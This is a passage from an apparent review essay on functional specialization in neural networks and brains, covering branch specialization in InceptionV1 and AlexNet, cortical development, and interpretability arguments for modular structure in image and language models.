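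These results strongly support the idea that general training can produce functional specialization. They also complicate the comparison with branches, because they show that functions can separate without them. The face units were scattered among other units in the same layers, with no structural barrier between them. Prince and colleagues explain why cells might come to respond to faces, but not why those cells lie together in one patch of tissue, as they do in a brain region.

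### A rival account of the streams

Finzi, Margalit and colleagues address location directly in *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*. Their model arranges its units in space. They trained it to learn generally useful representations of images and to make nearby units respond similarly, without dividing it into pathways in advance. When they tested it against a very large set of human brain scans, it reproduced the separation between the streams and their different responses. Models trained for the separate behaviors that the streams supposedly serve fitted the brain data poorly.

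The pressure for neighbors to respond alike stands in for the brain's need to limit wiring. Connections take up space and energy, so a brain needs less of both if cells that work together are close together. According to *Topographic DCNNs trained on a single self-supervised task capture the functional organization*, an earlier abstract on the same idea, the match to human data was best when this pressure was weighted appropriately and the training used no labels. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, reached a related conclusion about smaller regions. When they laid out a network's representations on a smooth map, face-selective and scene-selective regions appeared without anyone specifying separate modules.

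Finzi and colleagues' account of what creates the division between streams conflicts with that of Bakhtiari and colleagues. In Finzi and colleagues' model, the division emerges from a local rule, whereas Bakhtiari and colleagues built two pathways and let training determine what each one did. Human data seem the better test of human streams, but neither model shows how a real brain develops.

The two accounts share some logic with *Branch Specialization*. Voss and colleagues suggested that if a network has to be split into parts that can barely communicate, it makes sense to keep similar features together because they probably need to share more information. Separating the branches is a crude version of a wiring cost, since connections within a branch are unrestricted and connections between branches are impossible until the branches rejoin.

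Training can therefore produce brain-like functions, but in these models a division between functions had a definite location only when the researchers also built in pathways or a spatial constraint.

### Do brains specialize for the same reason?

In their comment, Nolan and Hawes said they were struck by how robustly branches specialize without complex design rules for each one. They suggested that the mechanisms that initially separate cortical pathways may be critical. On this view, development might have to build the pathways but not specify everything each will do. They did not conclude that neuroscientists are wrong to expect separate developmental mechanisms for each area.

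Voss and colleagues also noted that specialization seems to emerge even without predetermined branches. They analyzed the connections between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, where there are no branches. They took the strength of each connection, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, and used singular value decomposition, a method that extracts the main patterns from a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated color neurons from black-and-white ones, which means that the two groups tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer. Branches may therefore separate neurons along a division that training would have produced anyway.

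AlexNet is better evidence than InceptionV1 for the absence of branch-specific rules, because AlexNet's halves are identical, while InceptionV1's designers gave its branches filters of different sizes. But AlexNet's halves can swap roles from one training run to the next, whereas human face regions turn up in much the same places from person to person. Something in the brain must therefore determine which tissue does what, and the argument does not account for it.

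Genes partly determine where brain regions form. *Development and Arealization of the Cerebral Cortex* (Cadwell et al., 2019) proposes that genetic programs and local chemical signals first lay out broad "proto-regions", which neural activity later refines into areas with sharp boundaries. In 2001, Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of one of these signals, the growth factor FGF8, at the back of the developing cortex in mouse embryos. Some of the mice grew a partial duplicate of the area that represents the whiskers. AlexNet has no comparable mechanism to determine which of its halves will detect color.

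Experience matters more for smaller regions. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys without letting them see any faces. The monkeys did not develop the usual face-selective regions, though they did develop regions for other categories, and the map of the visual field across their cortex was normal. The researchers propose that this map is present at birth and that monkeys normally look straight at faces, so faces keep stimulating the same part of it. That would explain why face regions form in consistent places without a built-in template for faces. Similarly, a network's structure is set before training, and the input then determines which features form within it.

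Face-selective regions may develop even in people who have never seen a face. Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) found that people blind from birth showed face-selective responses in roughly the usual region when they explored model faces by touch. This suggests that the region's long-range connections, which may exist before much experience, help determine its function. It doesn't prove that face regions are innate, because the participants had felt faces and heard voices all their lives.

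A visible division in the visual cortex may not serve a purpose. Rentzeperis and colleagues note that blobs occur even in primates with no color vision. In one nocturnal monkey with a single type of cone, cells inside and outside the blobs did not differ in the properties researchers measured. One proposal is that such repeating patterns are by-products of development. AlexNet's designers likewise split the network into halves for practical convenience, and the halves acquired different functions only in training.

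Brains and networks may still share a computational reason for specializing. *A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment in which Dobs and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one on faces and the other on objects. Each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it, so features that suit one task evidently don't suit the other equally well. A brain could therefore benefit from separating the two sets of features, and doing so could also reduce the wiring it needs. The wiring benefit doesn't apply to InceptionV1, because its training ignores the distance between neurons.

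The third premise holds only in part. In both the network and the brain, learning can give parts of an existing structure functions that nobody specified. But the brain also has genetic signals, an early map of the visual field and a constraint that favors short connections, which help determine where each function is located.

### Differences in construction

The designers of InceptionV1 fixed its branches in advance, so training could not move the boundaries between them or enlarge a branch that needed more room. In the cortex, boundaries between regions form during development, and activity can refine them. A theory of specialization therefore also has to explain the size and position of a brain region, which it does not have to do for a branch.

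The branches of an Inception block rejoin after at most two convolutions, whereas the brain's visual streams run through a series of areas. These areas send information back to earlier ones as well as forward. Bakhtiari and colleagues kept the pathways in their network separate for ten blocks, which makes it a closer model of the streams than a single Inception block.

The 5x5 branch of mixed3b is also far smaller than a cortical area, with 96 neurons rather than millions. These counts exaggerate the difference, because each of the 96 neurons covers the whole image, while a brain needs separate cells for different parts of the visual field. Even so, a branch with 96 filters has room for only a few families of features. Thirty curve-related neurons take up almost a third of it, so the apparent curve region may be closer in scale to one of the small clusters in V4 than to the visual cortex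 or Broca's area.

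## What interpretability researchers infer from specialization

Interpretability researchers hope that specialization will let them study networks in pieces larger than a single neuron. If the same specialized parts turn up in many networks, findings about one network might also apply to others. Researchers have also treated the brain's specialized regions as a reason to look for such parts. Evidence for one of these arguments does not always support the others.

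### The argument from scale

*Branch Specialization* opens by comparing the study of neural networks to anatomy. Most of the Circuits thread had examined neurons and the connections between them, which the paper likens to "tiny little veins", while anatomists mostly work with larger structures such as the heart. Voss and colleagues asked whether neural networks also have larger structures comparable to organs.

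Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains that this matters more for large models because a large language model has millions of neurons and probably many more features, too many to read one at a time. Olah hopes that the features are organized, so that the whole remains understandable, like a large but well-structured database. Olah was the first to notice branch specialization and co-wrote the 2021 article, so the two works do not represent independent views.

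The argument requires that related features group together and that researchers can find a group without first labeling all its members, since labeling them all would save no work. In InceptionV1, the counts depended on labels that researchers had already given to individual neurons, which is why there was no count for mixed4a.

For Olah, any account of larger units would have to rest on an understanding of the smaller ones, because a researcher who starts from a plausible guess can easily find false support for it. For example, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activity may seem to reveal a dog-head detector when the layer has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head.

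Olah also calls the main result about branches not very satisfying. It applies only to networks whose designers built in branches, and it breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition. Voss and colleagues had partly addressed the first problem by pointing to residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input. Because these outputs add up, one can picture the blocks as parallel branches. The researchers typically saw blocks specialize in very deep residual networks but gave no counts.

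### Looking for groups in a network without branches

Olah finds more promise in a small experiment near the end of the 2021 article, in which singular value decomposition separated color neurons from black-and-white ones in layers without branches. The method starts from a table of absolute connection strengths, with a row for each neuron in the first layer and a column for each in the second. It breaks the table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern gives every neuron a score, and neurons with similar scores tend to connect to similar neurons in the other layer.

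The second-strongest pattern seemed to sort neurons by frequency, which led Voss and colleagues to predict how their four-branch network would divide. Networks trained on either ImageNet or Places showed both the color and frequency patterns, although the researchers put a question mark after each pattern's label in their diagram.

The test covers only two layers at the start of the network, where color and black-and-white features are easy to tell apart. It doesn't show that curves or animal parts form groups in later layers without branches.

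Another difficulty is that the scores in the strongest pattern can't have opposite signs when the table has no negative numbers. The scores mainly rank neurons by connection strength, unless someone first centers the table by subtracting averages. Two invented examples show what can go wrong. Each has one color neuron and one black-and-white neuron connected to the same two neurons in the next layer.

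| Example | Color neuron's connections | Black-and-white neuron's connections | Scores without centering | Scores after subtracting column averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different strength, same preferences | 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 0.97 and 0.24 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Same strength, different preferences | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 and −0.71 |

Only the second example contains the kind of grouping Voss and colleagues were looking for. Without centering, the strongest pattern separates the two neurons in the first example but not in the second. Subtracting the average of each column makes the examples look identical. A researcher would also have to subtract the average of each row to distinguish the examples using these scores.

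The article doesn't mention centering, but the researchers may have done it. The list of contributions calls these "weight PCA experiments", and principal component analysis (PCA) normally includes subtracting column averages. If they didn't subtract them, the color result may reflect only a difference in connection strength. The frequency result would be more secure, because every pattern after the first must contain scores of both signs. The four-branch network avoids this problem, but it has branches, so it can't show directly that the groups exist without them.

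### From separate wiring to separate functions

Béna and Goodman found in toy networks that groups of neurons with few connections between them may not do different jobs. Their study, published in Nature Communications in January 2025, used a network of two densely connected modules and varied the number of connections between them. Each module received a picture of one handwritten digit. If both digits were odd or both were even, the network had to name the digit shown to one module. Otherwise, it had to name the digit shown to the other.

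The modules specialized only weakly, even when their wiring was highly modular by the usual measure, Q. Here Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), where p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between the modules disappear. The weak specialization is surprising because the task seems ideal for it. Each module could recognize its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

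Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, had reported an even sharper threshold. They measured specialization in three ways:

- how well a researcher could read each digit from a module's output through a bottleneck of five neurons;
- how many of the weights most useful for recognizing a digit were in each module;
- how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit remained the same and the other changed.

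The bottleneck and similarity measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. With 100 neurons in each module, this means that fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the modules were present in each direction. The measure based on weights rose earlier, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4.

The branches of an Inception block share no information until they rejoin, so within the block they are at the extreme of separation, where specialization did appear. The result weakens the argument from scale more for networks without branches, because groups of neurons in those networks probably have many connections between them. A researcher who finds such groups in the weights can't assume that they have separate functions.

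The 2025 study also included modules that each received both digits. This is closer to an Inception block, whose branches all share an input. Specialization was weaker and depended mainly on the modules' size. They divided the work when neither had enough neurons to recognize both digits, which gives some support to Voss and colleagues' view that small branches specialize more clearly. Specialization could also change while the network was running, as a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to represent the other one. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that these are small networks doing simple tasks, and that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity.

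In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) found a similar gap between structure and function in image classifiers. Training the weights to form clusters reduced accuracy and did not by itself make the clusters specialize in kinds of objects. The researchers then made groups of neurons compete, so that only the group responding most strongly to a picture stayed active. With competition, related classes went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

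### The argument from recurrence

Olah and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* that if the same features and circuits form in many networks, studying one network also helps researchers understand others. Olah repeats the argument in the 2023 essay. If features and circuits did not recur, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models important enough to study separately. Olah compares this to a world in which every animal species had an unrelated anatomy, where hardly anyone would study animals other than humans and a few domestic ones.

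AlexNet's recurring split between color and black-and-white supports the argument, but only for a broad division in the first layers. Which half handles color can change between training runs, so a researcher can expect a retrained network to have a color half but has to check which one it is. The evidence for curves is largely anecdotal. Even if two networks each have a curve branch, they could compute curves differently, so a finding about how one works would not necessarily apply to the other.

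### The argument from precedent

Few researchers openly argue that networks probably have specialized regions because brains do. Voss and colleagues don't make this argument, and Olah describes branches and brain regions as "perhaps vaguely similar". They use the brain for ideas about what to look for in networks, but not as evidence that networks contain it.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow from neuroscience more systematically, but they mainly borrow its methods. They recommend the framework of the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the task a system performs, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Locating a function mostly addresses the physical parts. A researcher who knows that one branch detects curves still has to work out the steps it follows to do so.

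He et al. cite branch specialization as an example of modules forming through learning, and say that research on locating functions in artificial networks is still at an early stage. They also repeat the warning from neuroscience that some brain regions serve many functions. The comparison with the brain therefore gives reasons to expect both specialized parts and parts with no single job.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used the brain as a source of hypotheses. Brain areas with related functions tend to lie close together, so the researchers asked whether the same was true of features that become active in the same passages of text. They examined about 16,000 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. They sorted the features into "lobes" by how often they were active together in blocks of 256 tokens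 (words or parts of words), then checked whether features from the same lobe pointed in similar directions in the layer's activity.

Features that were active together also tended to be close together, far more than if they had been placed at random. When the researchers divided the features into two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. When they used three, the English lobe split mainly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

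Unlike branches and brain regions, these lobes are groups of directions. One neuron can contribute to features in several lobes, so researchers can't remove a lobe just by switching off a separate set of neurons. Li and colleagues didn't test what the model would lose without a lobe, and they say that their playful analogies "are not meant to be precise". The lobes are also of limited help in managing the number of features, because two roughly equal lobes contain about 8,000 each, and a label such as "code and math" gives little information about any one feature.

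### Groups that share layers in language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for functional groups in networks without built-in branches. The researchers tested six language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on up to 46 tasks each. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain.

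Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. For every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. This estimates how much the answer would change if the neuron took its value from the other problem. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set.

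The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Even tasks in the same domain use mostly different top neurons, since for two sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that each task shares only about 23% of its top neurons with the other. The 3.0% overlap between domains is low, but well above the roughly 0.05% expected for two random sets of this size.

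To test whether the neurons had a causal role, Han and colleagues took those most important for one task and changed their activity while the model did another task. They replaced it with the activity the neurons would have had on an alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The effect was especially selective for language, where changing the neurons important for one task reduced accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. The difference was smaller for social reasoning (7.9 points against 2.0) and was not statistically significant.

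This procedure is harsher than a lesion because it feeds the model misleading information. When the researchers set the neurons to zero in one model, the loss within formal reasoning was 6.2 points instead of 32.9, still larger than the loss in other domains. The separation also weakens as the groups grow. With the top 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, partly because larger sets overlap more anyway.

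The study bears on the argument from scale because it shows that functional groups can exist without separate branches. But neurons from all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and later layers, so researchers can't tell from the architecture which neurons belong together. They found the groups by choosing tasks and estimating how much each neuron contributed to them. This method can't reveal a function that nobody thought to test, and it doesn't explain how the neurons in a group solve a problem.

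The results give more support to the argument from recurrence. The ranking of task pairs by neuron overlap was similar across six models from four families, with an average correlation of 0.70. The pattern of which tasks share neurons recurred, so a researcher studying a new model could expect arithmetic and code to share neurons but would still have to find those neurons.

The study's categories, which came from neuroscience, partly determine whether it supports the argument from precedent. Han and colleagues note that researchers have never tested many of the tasks directly against brain responses. Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary and sometimes a template, so their neurons could overlap because of the wording rather than the reasoning.

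A clustering method that grouped the tasks by neuron overlap, without using the domain labels, produced four groups that largely matched the four domains. The match scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts' wording or meaning scored at most 0.39. The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that failed at the reasoning tasks, and found only the division between language and everything else.

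These controls make it unlikely that shared wording explains the whole result. They don't show that the brain's categories are the best ones, because the researchers set the number of groups to four and didn't compare their domains with another set of categories. A harder test would include tasks that involve more than one domain, such as working out who owes whom money after an argument.

Han and colleagues mostly reason in the opposite direction from the argument from precedent. They take the similarity between language models and brains as a sign that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. They also take it as evidence that modularity can arise without the brain's need to save energy, since nothing in the models' training penalizes active neurons. They compare the similarity to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats. The comparison is imperfect because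 language models learn from text that people wrote, so some of the shared organization could come from the way people write about numbers, objects and each other.
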